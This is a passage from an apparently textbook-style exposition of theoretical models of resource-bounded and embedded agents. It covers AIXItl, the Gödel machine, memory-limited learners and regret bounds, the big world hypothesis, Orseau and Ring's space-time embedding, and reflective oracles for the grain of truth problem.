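If $l$ ran on a machine that was faster by a constant factor, it would match every rival on the original machine in all sufficiently complex environments. The definition speeds up the machine instead of allowing the program more time, because these programs control how long they run.

This looser standard allows one program to handle a deadline that nobody knows in advance. The program runs the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, one after another. If the deadline is $T$ seconds, the first program designed for a deadline of at least $T$ takes less than $2T$, and less than $4T$ together with all the programs before it. A machine four times as fast therefore finishes this program before the deadline, with an answer at least as good as the best possible answer on the original machine.

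If the deadline is nine seconds, for example, the first five programs take at most $1+2+4+8+16=31$ seconds on the original machine, and 7.75 seconds on the faster one. The proof depends on the doubling, because if the time limits grew by one second each time, reaching a limit of $T$ would take about $T^2/2$ seconds, and no constant increase in speed would be enough for every $T$.

The agent also needs to know when to stop, and if there is a deadline, a signal at that moment is enough. If each second of delay lowers the agent's utility instead, the right time to stop depends on the size of that loss, so Russell and Subramanian give the program a target quality at which to stop. In their mail-sorting simulation, the universal program on a machine four times as fast had higher throughput and accuracy than the specially optimised program on the original machine, for every arrival rate they tried.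 A factor of four is modest, but the definition allows any constant $k$, and the guarantee means little if $k$ is enormous.

### AIXItl

The mail sorter chooses among a few ready-made procedures. Hutter designed AIXI*tl* to compete with every agent program that is at most $l$ bits long and takes at most $t$ steps for each decision. In every cycle, it runs all the eligible programs and takes the action of the program that seems best. But a program's expected reward under AIXI's mixture of environments is not computable, and the program's own estimate of that reward could be far too high.

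Hutter therefore requires a proof. Each program must output an action together with an estimate of its future reward, and it is eligible only if there is a proof that the estimate never exceeds its true expected reward under the mixture. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate every string of $l_P$ bits, check which ones are valid proofs that some program never overestimates itself, and keep those programs.
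2. Discard programs longer than $l$ bits. Whenever a remaining program takes more than $t$ steps to answer, set its estimate to zero.
3. In every cycle, run all the remaining programs on the history so far and take the action of the one with the highest estimate.

Some programs can meet the proof requirement because the optimal value can be approximated from below. A program that stops the approximation after a fixed number of steps and reports the result so far never overestimates its reward. With more steps, its estimate gets closer to the optimal value.

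Hutter proved that, after every history, AIXI*tl* has an estimate at least as high as that of any program within the limits on length, time and proof. The guarantee covers provable estimates, which may differ widely from actual rewards. Suppose one program's action is worth 0.9 but has a proven estimate of 0.2, while another's is worth 0.5 and has a proven estimate of 0.4. AIXI*tl* follows the second program. A program that chooses good actions therefore has no influence if its proven estimates are too low. A program also has no influence if its estimates are always valid but no proof of this has $l_P$ bits or fewer.

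Each decision takes time of order $2^l\,t$, and the initial search for proofs takes time of order $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$. If programs can be up to 100 bits long, about 12 characters of text, and each runs for a microsecond, one decision takes about three million times the age of the universe. The proof search takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program.

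The factor $2^l$ doesn't depend on how long the agent runs, so in theory AIXI*tl* is slower than its competitors only by a constant factor after the set-up. But the time limit applies to each competitor, not to AIXI*tl*, so the environment has to wait while AIXI*tl* runs them all. If each clock tick allows only $t$ steps, AIXI*tl* can't choose its action in time.

Hutter's example of an encrypted message shows that an agent can need few observations to learn a task that takes very long to compute. A short program can recover the message by factoring the public key, so AIXI needs little evidence to learn to read it. But factoring the key takes so long that no practical set-up time would be enough for AIXI*tl* to do it.

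Switching between programs also causes a problem, because each program must be able to continue from whatever situation the others have left. Even a strong chess player may struggle to finish an attack that someone else began. Hutter expects this to matter less when the task divides into loosely connected episodes.

### The Gödel machine

Proofs can also help replace a slow program with a faster one. The algorithm in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* starts from a program that solves a problem correctly. It searches through proofs of increasing length for other programs that give the same outputs within a stated time, and runs the one with the lowest time bound found so far. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, extends proof search to the agent's entire program, including the part that searches for proofs.

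A Gödel machine starts with any program for choosing actions and spends part of its time searching for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial program, the resources its computations use, its utility function and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The machine switches to a new program when it finds a proof that switching now has higher expected utility than keeping the present program and continuing to search.

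Suppose the agent can expect a reward of 100 if it never changes its program, and 120 if it switches to a certain new one. It doesn't switch if continuing to search for a still better program has an expected value of 130. If continuing is worth only 110, and the agent can prove this, it switches.

Schmidhuber proved that every such rewrite is optimal, in the sense that making it has higher expected utility than waiting for a better one. The proof is short because this is the condition for making a rewrite. It assumes that the axioms are true and consistent. Since the axioms also describe the proof search, the comparison includes the time spent searching, and the machine doesn't need a separate higher-level program to decide how long to search.

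The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a first rewrite, and it puts no limit on how long the search may take. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful rewrites may have no proof. The machine may also lack the axioms it needs about its environment. To prove that a faster vision program will earn a robot more reward, for example, it needs axioms about what the robot will see. Until it finds a proof, it performs no better than its initial program, and the search takes up some of its time.

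The two designs therefore fail in practice for different reasons. AIXI*tl* needs a known but impossibly long time for each decision. A Gödel machine could start acting immediately on an ordinary computer, but nothing guarantees that it would ever improve.

### Charging an agent for its work

More recent theory counts the computation that programs use instead of proving things about them. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) fixes a task, a system and a limit on the extra information the system may receive, and asks how little work the system needs to reach a given level of performance. He defines the system's grasp as the levels it can reach with each amount of work. A system with poor grasp may still succeed by "grind," which means doing a lot of work. Two programs that compute the same policy have the same universal intelligence, but one may have a much better grasp. Some pairs of systems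 have no clear ranking, because one does better with a small amount of work and the other with a large amount.

The limit on information is necessary because information can replace computation. A program that searches for a secret 20-bit string by testing every candidate may need about a million tests. A hint that gives the first ten bits reduces this to 1,024.

AIXI favours simple environments regardless of how much computation it takes to predict them. Sunehag gives the example of a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, each cell becomes 1 if it differs from its right-hand neighbour and 0 otherwise. The rule is short, but working out one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulation takes 524,800 updates. Most of the terms cancel, however, so the cell is 1 after 1,024 steps exactly when its starting value differed from that of the cell 1,024 places to the right. An agent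 that knows this only has to move along the row and compare two starting values.

A work-bounded agent in Sunehag's sense has a fixed machine and a stored state that changes as it learns. The state may contain programs, data and unfinished calculations. Reading observations, choosing what to compute and updating beliefs all count as work, so the agent has to decide whether to build a resource that may save work later. Suppose a table of results takes 1,000 units of work to build and 2 per task to maintain, and saves 12 units per use. If the agent uses the table on every task, it recovers the work of building it after 100 tasks. If it uses the table only on tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it never recovers that work, because the savings grow as the logarithm of the number of tasks while the maintenance grows in proportion to that number.

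Sunehag also describes a search for useful routines that doesn't rely on proofs. It tries every routine up to a given length on a fixed set of training tasks, alternating each one with a slow exhaustive method that is certain to finish, so a routine that runs forever can't stall the search. The search keeps the routine that requires the least total work, including the work of checking answers. Each task must have a test that can recognise a correct answer in finite time. The number of routines still grows exponentially with their length, as in AIXI*tl*, and the chosen routine may save no work on later tasks.

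Choosing between plans also takes computation, and Sunehag includes it in the total computation each plan requires. This makes it possible to say which of two complete plans requires less, but it doesn't give the agent a quick way to find the better one. An agent that decides for itself what to build while it acts therefore still faces the regress that bounded optimality leaves to the designer.

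## Agents with less memory than their environment

The policies in most of the theorems so far act on the whole history, which grows at every step. A real agent has to act on a summary of it. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe such an agent with two rules:

$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid u_t),\qquad u_{t+1}\sim\psi(\cdot\mid u_t,a_t,o_t)$$

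Here $u_t$ is the agent state, everything the agent keeps from its history. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$ that depends only on this state. The update rule $\psi$ combines the old state with the latest action and observation into a new state. For a neural network that learns as it runs, the agent state includes the network's parameters, the current input and any past examples the agent stores for further training. The agent can't reread its history, so any information the update rule leaves out is lost unless the agent observes it again.

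Limiting an agent's state is different from limiting its computing time. An agent could store its whole history and still act quickly by looking up a few random entries. An agent with one bit of memory could compute for years before each decision, but it would have only that bit to use. Kumar and colleagues note that the two limits usually go together in practice, because a larger network takes longer to update and a larger store takes longer to search. Bounded optimality allows for both limits, since a machine has a fixed speed and memory.

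An agent with fixed memory can't keep even some very simple records. To track the exact average of a series of coin tosses, it has to distinguish $n+1$ possible numbers of heads after $n$ tosses. The memory required is about 20 bits after a million tosses and grows without limit, so the agent eventually has to round.

AIXI and Thompson sampling both keep track of which environments might be the true one and act on those beliefs. This approach fails if the true environment is too large to store. In a Markov decision process with a million states and four actions, the table of transition probabilities can have four trillion entries. An agent with room for a billion numbers couldn't store the correct table even if it were given one, so it has to choose which information about the environment to keep.

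### An agent with one bit of memory

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with an environment that shows one bit at a time. The next bit differs from the current one with a fixed probability $p$ that the agent does not know. The agent predicts each bit and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. Suppose $p$ is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. An agent with unlimited memory can count how often the bit flips, work out $p$, and then be right 90 percent of the time.

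An agent with one bit of memory can't do this, because it would need to store both the last bit and a guess about $p$ to decide whether to repeat or reverse that bit. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the best one-bit agent stores the last bit and predicts a flip if the average of $p$ under the prior is above 1/2. Here the average is 1/2, so the agent may as well always repeat the last bit. It is then right 90 percent of the time if $p=0.1$ and 10 percent of the time if $p=0.9$.

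Their rule isn't the best one for every prior, because a randomised rule does better here. Let the agent store its own prediction, keep it while it is right, and change it with probability 3/8 after each mistake. It is then right 80 percent of the time if $p=0.1$ and 40 percent if $p=0.9$, for an average of 60 percent. More memory helps much more:

| What the agent stores | Memory | Average reward | Regret per step |
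|---|---|---|---|
| The last bit | 1 bit | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Its own prediction, with the randomised rule | 1 bit | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The last two bits | 2 bits | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| The last four bits | 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| The whole history | Unlimited | Approaches 0.90 | Approaches 0 |

The two-bit agent predicts that the next bit will equal the second-to-last bit. The four-bit agent predicts that the next bit will flip if at least two of the last three steps were flips, and that it will stay the same otherwise.

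No one-bit agent can bring its regret to zero. To earn 0.9 when $p=0.1$, it must almost always predict that the next bit will match the last one. Every combination of old state and last bit keeps occurring, so its update rule must always choose the state in which the agent predicts a match. But the agent uses the same rule when $p=0.9$, where predicting a match earns only 0.1.

An agent with a larger fixed memory has the same problem to a lesser degree. If it can still change its conclusion about $p$, a long enough run of misleading bits will make it do so, and such runs keep occurring. If it can't, it may keep a wrong first conclusion forever.

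The regret persists only because $p$ could be on either side of 1/2. If the agent knew that $p$ was below 1/2, it would repeat the last bit whatever the exact value of $p$, and one bit of memory would be enough. The agent needs to remember only the facts that affect which action is best.

### A learning target that changes

Kumar and colleagues use the term "learning target" for whatever an agent is learning about. For the agent with unlimited memory, the target is $p$, and once it knows $p$ accurately it has nothing more to learn. The other agent stores only the last bit it observed, so it never learns $p$, and Kumar and colleagues describe it as following a target that changes at every step. They conclude that an agent with too little capacity may need to keep learning even in an environment whose rules never change.

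Their example of electricity prices is more realistic. Suppose prices follow one pattern in summer and another in winter. A large network can learn both patterns and then stop changing. A network too small to hold both does better by relearning each pattern when its season arrives.

Kumar and colleagues score agents by their average reward over an unlimited future, so forgetting the summer pattern in winter doesn't count as a failure. Remembering something that never becomes useful again doesn't raise this score. Rewards over any finite stretch of time don't affect it either, so an agent that wastes its first 10,000 steps can score as well as one that doesn't.

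### How much a given memory can help

Kumar and colleagues measure the information in an agent state by its entropy $H(u_t)$, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to record it. An agent's information capacity is the upper limit on this quantity. They then consider agents that assign a probability to each possible observation and score the logarithm of the probability they gave to the one that occurs. Compared with an agent that remembers nothing, an agent that makes the best use of its state improves its expected score by

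$$I(o_t;u_t)\;\le\;H(u_t),$$

where $I(o_t;u_t)$ is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the next observation. An agent's memory therefore can't improve its predictions by more bits than it contains.

An agent's memory may improve its predictions by far fewer bits than it holds. In the bit-flipping environment, an agent that remembers everything eventually gains 0.53 bits per step over one that remembers nothing. Storing only the last bit gains nothing, because an agent that doesn't know the flip probability $p$ still finds both values of the next bit equally likely. Storing the last two bits gains 0.32 bits per step.

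An agent with unlimited memory that doesn't know $p$ at the start loses at most one bit on this score over its whole life, compared with an agent that knows $p$, because one bit is enough to specify which of the two values is correct. The agent that stores only the last bit loses 0.53 bits at every step.

Kumar and colleagues divide the loss from limited memory into two parts. Forgetting means discarding useful information that the agent once had, and implasticity means failing to take in useful information from a new observation. Neither part counts information that the agent receives again before it needs it.

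A simple example of the trade-off is an agent that tracks a drifting quantity by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each noisy reading. A large fraction generally causes more forgetting and a small one more implasticity. The best fraction is smaller when the quantity drifts more slowly, because old readings then stay useful for longer. In this model, the best fraction does not depend on the agent's capacity.

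### Regret bounds with agent states

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* bounds the reward an agent can lose by compressing its history. The agent state includes a situational state $s=\phi(h)$, which summarises the history $h$ by a fixed rule, such as keeping only the last few frames of a video game. It also includes a table of estimated values for every combination of situational state and action.

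Two histories with the same situational state share a row of the table, even if an action is worth more after one than after the other. The distortion is the largest such difference:

$$\Delta=\max_{s,a}\left[\sup_{h:\phi(h)=s}Q^*(h,a)-\inf_{h:\phi(h)=s}Q^*(h,a)\right]$$

Here $Q^*(h,a)$ is the discounted value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. The full definition takes the largest value of $\Delta$ over all sufficiently long planning horizons. In the copying environment with $\gamma=0.9$, playing 1 is worth 10 if the current bit is 1 and 9 if it is 0. An agent with only one situational state can't tell these cases apart, so its distortion is 1.

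The agent in the theorem uses an optimistic form of Q-learning. It starts with high estimates and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, so it keeps trying an action until the evidence counts against it. It also plans further ahead as it gets older, though only about 15 steps ahead after a million steps. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its long-run average reward $\lambda$ satisfies

$$\lambda^*-\lambda\;\le\;4\Delta,$$

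where $\lambda^*$ is the highest average reward of any policy, including policies that use the whole history. The best policy that uses only situational states loses at most $\Delta$ compared with $\lambda^*$, and the learning agent loses at most a further $3\Delta$ compared with that policy.

The number of environment states doesn't appear in the bound because the agent never represents them. The agent's table has $S\times A$ entries, where $S$ is the number of situational states and $A$ is the number of actions, and the time the agent needs to learn depends on both. The environment can be infinitely complex without making the table larger. The environment's complexity affects the loss only by making histories with the same situational state differ in value.

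The learning time also depends on the averaging time of the best policy that uses only situational states. A policy has averaging time $\tau$ if its average reward over the next $T$ steps is always within $\tau/T$ of its long-run average, whatever has happened before. The theorem covers environments of any size, but it requires $\tau$ to be finite for this policy. If the first action determines all later rewards, no policy has a finite averaging time, and the theorem does not apply.

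A matching example is meant to show that some loss of this size is unavoidable. An agent with two actions and a single situational state earns 1 whenever its action differs from its previous one. Alternating between the actions earns 1 at every step, and the distortion is 1. The proof covers only policies that always repeat one action. These earn 0, which would make the loss equal to the distortion. But an agent that picks its action by tossing a fair coin at every step earns 1/2 on average, so the unavoidable loss in this example is half the distortion.

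A modified copying environment repairs the argument. It shows one of 100 symbols at random and rewards the agent for copying it. An agent with one situational state can't get an average reward above 0.01, so it loses at least 0.99, while the distortion is still 1. As the number of symbols grows, the loss approaches the distortion. The upper bound is therefore within a factor of about four of the best possible.

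Some standard planning methods can lose nearly $\tau$ times the distortion, even when they know exactly how the environment works. With $\Delta=0.01$ and $\tau=50$, they can lose nearly 0.5 per step, while the Q-learning agent loses at most 0.04.

The guarantee on learning speed is much weaker. With ten situational states and two actions, the full regret bound allows the agent to earn nothing for about $3\times10^{18}$ steps. A version with smoother settings learned much faster in a simulated service station, where each customer pays one dollar, fast service costs 50 cents per step, and slow service is free but drives later customers away. Although the agent's situational state recorded only whether a customer was present, the agent learned to earn more than two simpler agents, which never switched from slow service.

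The Q-learning agent would also do well in the bit-flipping environment. If its situational state is the last bit, the distortion is zero, because for any fixed $p$ the last bit contains all the relevant information about the future. The table records whether repeating that bit is the better choice. This is consistent with the result for one-bit agents, because Kumar and colleagues count the table as part of the agent's memory. The agent also keeps a clock, which needs more bits as time passes, so its memory isn't strictly fixed.

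The theorem assumes that a designer has chosen the rule for summarising histories. It doesn't cover agents like MuZero, a program that learns such a rule from experience and so can reduce its own distortion.

### When a bounded agent has converged

In a small environment, an agent has converged when its behavior in each environment state stops changing. This definition is of little use if the agent can't identify those states and may never visit most of them twice. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) propose two definitions based on the agent's own state instead.

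Under the first definition, an agent has converged when the smallest number of states needed to describe its future behaviour can't decrease further. Suppose an agent in the bit-flipping environment counts flips for 100 steps and then commits to either repeating or reversing the last bit. At first, describing its behaviour takes many states because they have to track the count. After it commits, two states are enough, one for each value of the last bit, and the agent has converged. The number of states needed is a positive whole number that never rises, so every finite agent eventually converges in this sense, whether or not it has learned anything useful.

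Under the second definition, an agent has converged when its performance changes only if its internal state changes. Suppose an agent always repeats the last bit, but $p$ is 0.1 in summer and 0.9 in winter. Its behaviour converged at the start. But if performance means the expected reward over the next few steps, the agent does well in summer and badly in winter with the same bit in memory, so its performance hasn't converged.

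By the first definition, the agent that stores the last bit stops changing before it makes its first prediction, but Kumar and colleagues use it as an example of an agent that follows a changing target forever. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about what counts as learning.

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Abel, Barreto and colleagues, starts from a basis, a fixed set of simpler behaviours that an agent can be seen as searching through. An agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one of these behaviours and follows it from then on. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best available agents ever stops learning.

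Suppose $p=0.1$ and the basis contains only "always predict 0" and "always predict 1." The best agent repeats the last bit, so it keeps switching between these two behaviours and the problem is continual. If the basis also contains "repeat the last bit," the best agent settles on that behaviour immediately, so the same problem is no longer continual.

The definition therefore depends on a modelling choice, much as agency depends on a frame, though there is often a natural choice. For a neural network, the basis can be the set of behaviours the network can produce with fixed parameters, so an agent that must keep adjusting its parameters never stops learning. Whether a problem is continual also depends on which agents are available. If electricity prices follow a different pattern in each of two seasons, the problem is continual when only small networks are available, but not when the available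 networks include one large enough to learn both patterns.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton (2024) argue in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* that in many decision problems the environment is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can't perceive the environment's full state or represent the best action for every state. On this view, designers should look for methods that use limited resources well, rather than methods that would find the exact solution given enough resources.

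One objection is that computing power has grown exponentially, so a problem too large for today's agents may fit easily into later ones. The examples above give this some support. A larger network removes the need to relearn electricity prices every season, and four bits of memory remove most of the regret in the bit-flipping environment.

Javed and Sutton reply that the environment grows along with the agent. Better computers come with better sensors, which give the agent more data to process. The other computers and agents in the world also become more complex. A trading program with twice the memory may face rivals whose memory has also doubled. There is also a logical reason why an agent that runs inside its own environment can never hold a complete model of it.

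This reply is strong for markets and other settings where agents compete, but weaker for fixed tasks. The rules of chess don't become more complicated when computers improve, and giving a thermostat more memory doesn't change the room it heats. Javed and Sutton apply their claim to many problems, not all.

The size of the environment alone also doesn't determine how much reward an agent loses. A robot that cleans one flat lives in an enormous world, but almost nothing outside the flat affects which action is best. If its summary of the past has low distortion, the bound of $4\Delta$ guarantees that it can do nearly as well as an agent that remembers everything, however large the world is. A smaller world can be harder if many details of the past affect the right choice, as when a robot has to remember which of a thousand lockers holds each person's coat.

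## Agents inside the environment and among other agents

In the models so far, the modeller decides how much memory and computing time an agent has. A real robot's limits come from the world it acts in, because its memory and processor are objects in that world. The environment can therefore read or change the agent's program, or switch the agent off. It can also contain other agents that reason about this one. A model of two separate systems that exchange actions and observations leaves all of this out. Researchers call an agent "embedded" if it is part of the environment it acts on and the environment computes it.

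Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, survey the difficulties under four headings.

*Decision theory.* In the interaction loop, the environment is a function, so an agent that knows the function can compute the result of each action. An embedded agent's choice is a single event in a single world. If a robot knows its own program well enough to deduce that it will turn left, then asking what would happen if it turned right starts from a false premise, and logic alone doesn't settle the answer.

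*Embedded world-models.* The agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world. An agent with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible memory states, while a world of 100 bits has about $10^{30}$ states, so the agent can't have a different memory state for each state of the world. It could still store its own description, since a program can contain its own text, but it has no room for a full description of the rest of the world.

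*Robust delegation* is the problem an agent faces when it rewrites itself or builds a successor. The result may be more capable than the original agent, which then has to decide whether to trust reasoning it can't carry out in advance.

*Subsystem alignment* is the problem that an agent's parts may work against each other. If one part searches for plans and another approves them, the search may find plans that exploit the second part's mistakes.

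The survey is informal, and most of the formal work concerns the first two headings.

### A program that the environment runs

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the separation between agent and environment in stages. It starts with an agent that has a fixed amount of time and memory per step and outputs both an action and the program it will run next. In the next stage, the agent only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it gets. The environment can therefore upgrade, damage or erase the agent, but the agent still runs on an outside computer of unlimited speed.

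In the last stage, the environment also runs the program. Separate actions and observations are then unnecessary, because the environment can read and write the agent's memory directly. A time limit is also unnecessary, because the environment's dynamics determine how much the agent computes.

Let $\pi_t$ be the agent's program and data at step $t$, and let $\rho$ give the probability of each possible $\pi_t$ after the earlier ones. The best agent is

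$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1:\,\ell(\pi_1)\le l}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\left[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\right],$$

where $u$ is the utility of what has happened so far and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The limit of $l$ bits applies only to the initial program, which might otherwise be infinitely long. Later versions can be longer.

This formula has a single "max", over initial programs, where AIXI's has one at every step. Once the world is running, the agent's decisions are part of what the environment computes.

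This can change which program is best. Suppose a fast program earns 1 per step, while a self-checking one earns 0.8 because it spends time repairing its own memory. After each step, the environment corrupts the fast program with probability 0.1 and the self-checking one with probability 0.01. A corrupted program earns nothing from then on. With $\gamma=0.9$, the values are:

| Program | If nothing can alter it | If the environment can corrupt it |
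|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 5.3 |
| Self-checking | 8 | 7.3 |

Orseau and Ring's example uses John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on an infinite grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 for as long as one pattern inside it, its "heart," survives. Nothing in the square has to represent this utility function. Small moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best initial square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and it may have to learn about its surroundings to protect the heart.

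An environment that can read code can also give different rewards to two programs that compute the same policy. For any program, some environment always gives reward 0 to that program and 1 to every other. The earlier environments in which computable policies did badly had to predict the policy's actions, but this one only has to compare code. Orseau and Ring conclude that no agent does as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments.

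Orseau and Ring avoid the problem of how an agent should reason about itself. They give each initial program the score that results when the environment runs it, and the best program need not contain any self-knowledge. Bounded optimality avoids the regress of reasoning about reasoning in the same way. In Orseau and Ring's approach, though, the designer has to know $\rho$, and they concede that we know very little about $\rho$ for our own universe. The designer is also part of the environment, so the environment's computation determines the choice of initial program.

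The formula doesn't define the agent's boundary either. After the first step, the agent may spread, drift or merge with its surroundings, and $\pi_t$ is then only the part of the world on which the utility function is evaluated. A different utility function could count every cell in the grid that is on.

### A finite automaton in an infinite grid

Orseau and Ring leave the environment's rules open. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make them more specific in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, so that the world is bigger than the agent by construction. Their environments have infinitely many cells, but only finitely many are non-blank at any time. The environments are also universal (they can run any algorithm) and local (one fixed rule updates every cell from a finite neighbourhood).

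The Game of Life has both properties. Its patterns can simulate a universal Turing machine, and a cell's next value depends only on the 3-by-3 block around it. Its value after two steps depends on a 5-by-5 block, and after ten steps on a 21-by-21 block.

The agent is a finite automaton that occupies some of the cells. It has input cells, output cells and internal cells. One function computes the outputs from the inputs and the internal state, and another computes the next internal state from the same information.

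The main proposition assumes that, for some number of steps $k$, the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect the internal cells within $k$ steps. The agent then faces a partially observable Markov decision process with infinitely many states. The proof has three steps:

1. Because the rule is local, the internal cells after $k$ steps depend only on the present internal cells and the input cells. The automaton therefore has a well-defined update rule.
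2. The whole grid changes by a fixed rule that depends only on its present state, but the agent sees only the input cells. Its environment is therefore a Markov process that it observes in part.
3. The automaton chooses outputs from its inputs and its internal state, so it is a policy with memory.

The result depends on the assumption about the input cells, which ensures that nothing reaches the agent by another route. The proof also assumes that the output cells depend only on the input and internal cells. Under these conditions, the usual interaction loop between agent and environment appears inside the grid. The proof still holds if the agent is damaged, because a glider that wrecks the agent must first pass through the input cells. Its arrival counts as an observation, and the wreckage counts as the agent's next internal state.

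Because the agent is now part of the grid, it has limits however large it is. With ten internal cells, each on or off, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps if its input is constant. It can't read arbitrarily small parts of the world, because its input cells and internal machinery have a minimum size. The grid may also go through many steps while the agent completes one, so the environment no longer stays fixed while the agent computes.

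### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues then look for a goal that would keep such an agent learning forever. Let $b_t$ be the agent's input and output at step $t$. Its interactivity over the next $T$ steps is

$$K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1}),$$

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future behaviour when it can read the past behaviour. Interactivity is high when the future is complex in itself but easy to work out from the past. Here are approximate values for a future of 1,000 bits:

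| Future behaviour | Complexity alone | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New random bits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A repeat of 1,000 earlier random bits | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

They propose a thesis, which they call speculative, that interactivity measures the capability to keep adapting. The behaviour in the last row is a problem for the thesis because a tape loop could produce it.

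They also claim that the highest possible interactivity rises with the agent's capacity and never exceeds it by more than a constant. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the agent generates the behaviour, but the behaviour also includes inputs. If the world keeps showing the agent the same random million-bit string, even a one-bit agent that ignores it has an interactivity of about a million over one repetition. The limit holds when the agent observes only its own outputs.

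Since $K$ isn't computable, Lewandowski and colleagues replace complexity with prediction error. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. The agent's score is the error the predictor would make if it stopped learning now, minus the error it makes if it keeps learning. The agent therefore scores well by behaving in ways that the predictor can't yet predict but can soon learn to predict.

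They prove that an agent with this goal does worse if it stops learning. For the predictor, this follows directly from the definition, because once it stops changing, the two errors are equal and the score is zero. The theorem shows that a goal can require endless learning, but not that embedded agents with other goals need to keep learning.

The experiment has no outside environment. A policy network receives the agent's last action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produces the next one, while a linear predictor learns to predict these actions. Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep linear networks with deep networks that use ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The linear policy sustained its interactivity by producing slowly changing waves, which a linear predictor can predict as long as it keeps adjusting. The ReLU policy's interactivity collapsed, and its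 actions showed no predictable structure.

Wider linear networks did slightly better, and deeper ones did much better. Extra linear layers don't let a network compute any new functions, so they probably help by letting it change faster.

The result may reflect the training method more than the networks. The networks had at most four layers, but training followed each one through ten future steps, so a four-layer network behaved like one with 40 layers. Such training is often unstable, and Lewandowski and colleagues accept that this could partly explain why ReLU failed. The experiment also doesn't test the theory of embedding, because it didn't run an agent inside a grid.

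### Why AIXI doesn't expect to meet AIXI

An environment can also contain agents as powerful as the one under study. AIXI learns well in any environment its prior gives positive weight, but the prior covers only environments whose probabilities a program can at least approximate from below. AIXI isn't computable, so an environment where the observations include another AIXI's moves generally isn't either. The prior then gives the true environment no weight, and the guarantee that AIXI learns well doesn't apply.

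Adding such environments to the class isn't enough, because the best agent for the larger class is usually more powerful than anything in it. Two of these new agents would again be outside each other's class.

The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best policy for an agent whose beliefs range over that same class. It comes from a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about infinitely repeated games. If every player's prior has a grain of truth and every player acts optimally on its beliefs, play approaches an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing only its own policy. A Nash equilibrium is the case $\varepsilon = 0$.

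*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of policies that solves the problem for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At each step, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. For each step $t$, the class contains a policy $\pi_t$ that cooperates until step $t$ or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. It also contains $\pi_\infty$, which defects only after the other player has.

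Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and a player believes that its opponent either uses $\pi_\infty$ or will defect from the next step on. Defecting now is worth $5+0.9\times10=14$ in both cases. Cooperating until the opponent defects is worth 30 in the first case and 11.1 in the second, so the player should cooperate unless it gives the second case a probability above about 0.85. For any belief about which policy in the class the opponent uses, some policy in the class is a best response.

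But if the class also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may be to defect and later return to cooperation, which no policy in the class does. For more than 20 years, theorists had only small examples like this one.

### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced a year earlier. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query. They can query a reflective oracle about whether a given program $T$ outputs 1 on an input $x$ with probability greater than a number $p$. $T$ may toss coins and query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer either way or at random.

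The obvious threat is a contrary program like the one in the proof about the halting problem. This one asks whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A fixed answer is always wrong, but a random one need not be:

| Oracle's chance of answering yes | Program's chance of outputting 1 | Answer the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
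| 1/4 | 3/4 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | Either |
| 1 | 0 | No |

Only the third row is consistent. If the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly 1/2, so the rule permits the coin toss. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one oracle can satisfy the rule for all programs at once.

The oracle must also answer questions about programs that may never stop. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may assign the remaining 0.2 to either output. Its answers are consistent but don't reveal whether the program stops, so nobody can use the oracle to solve the halting problem.

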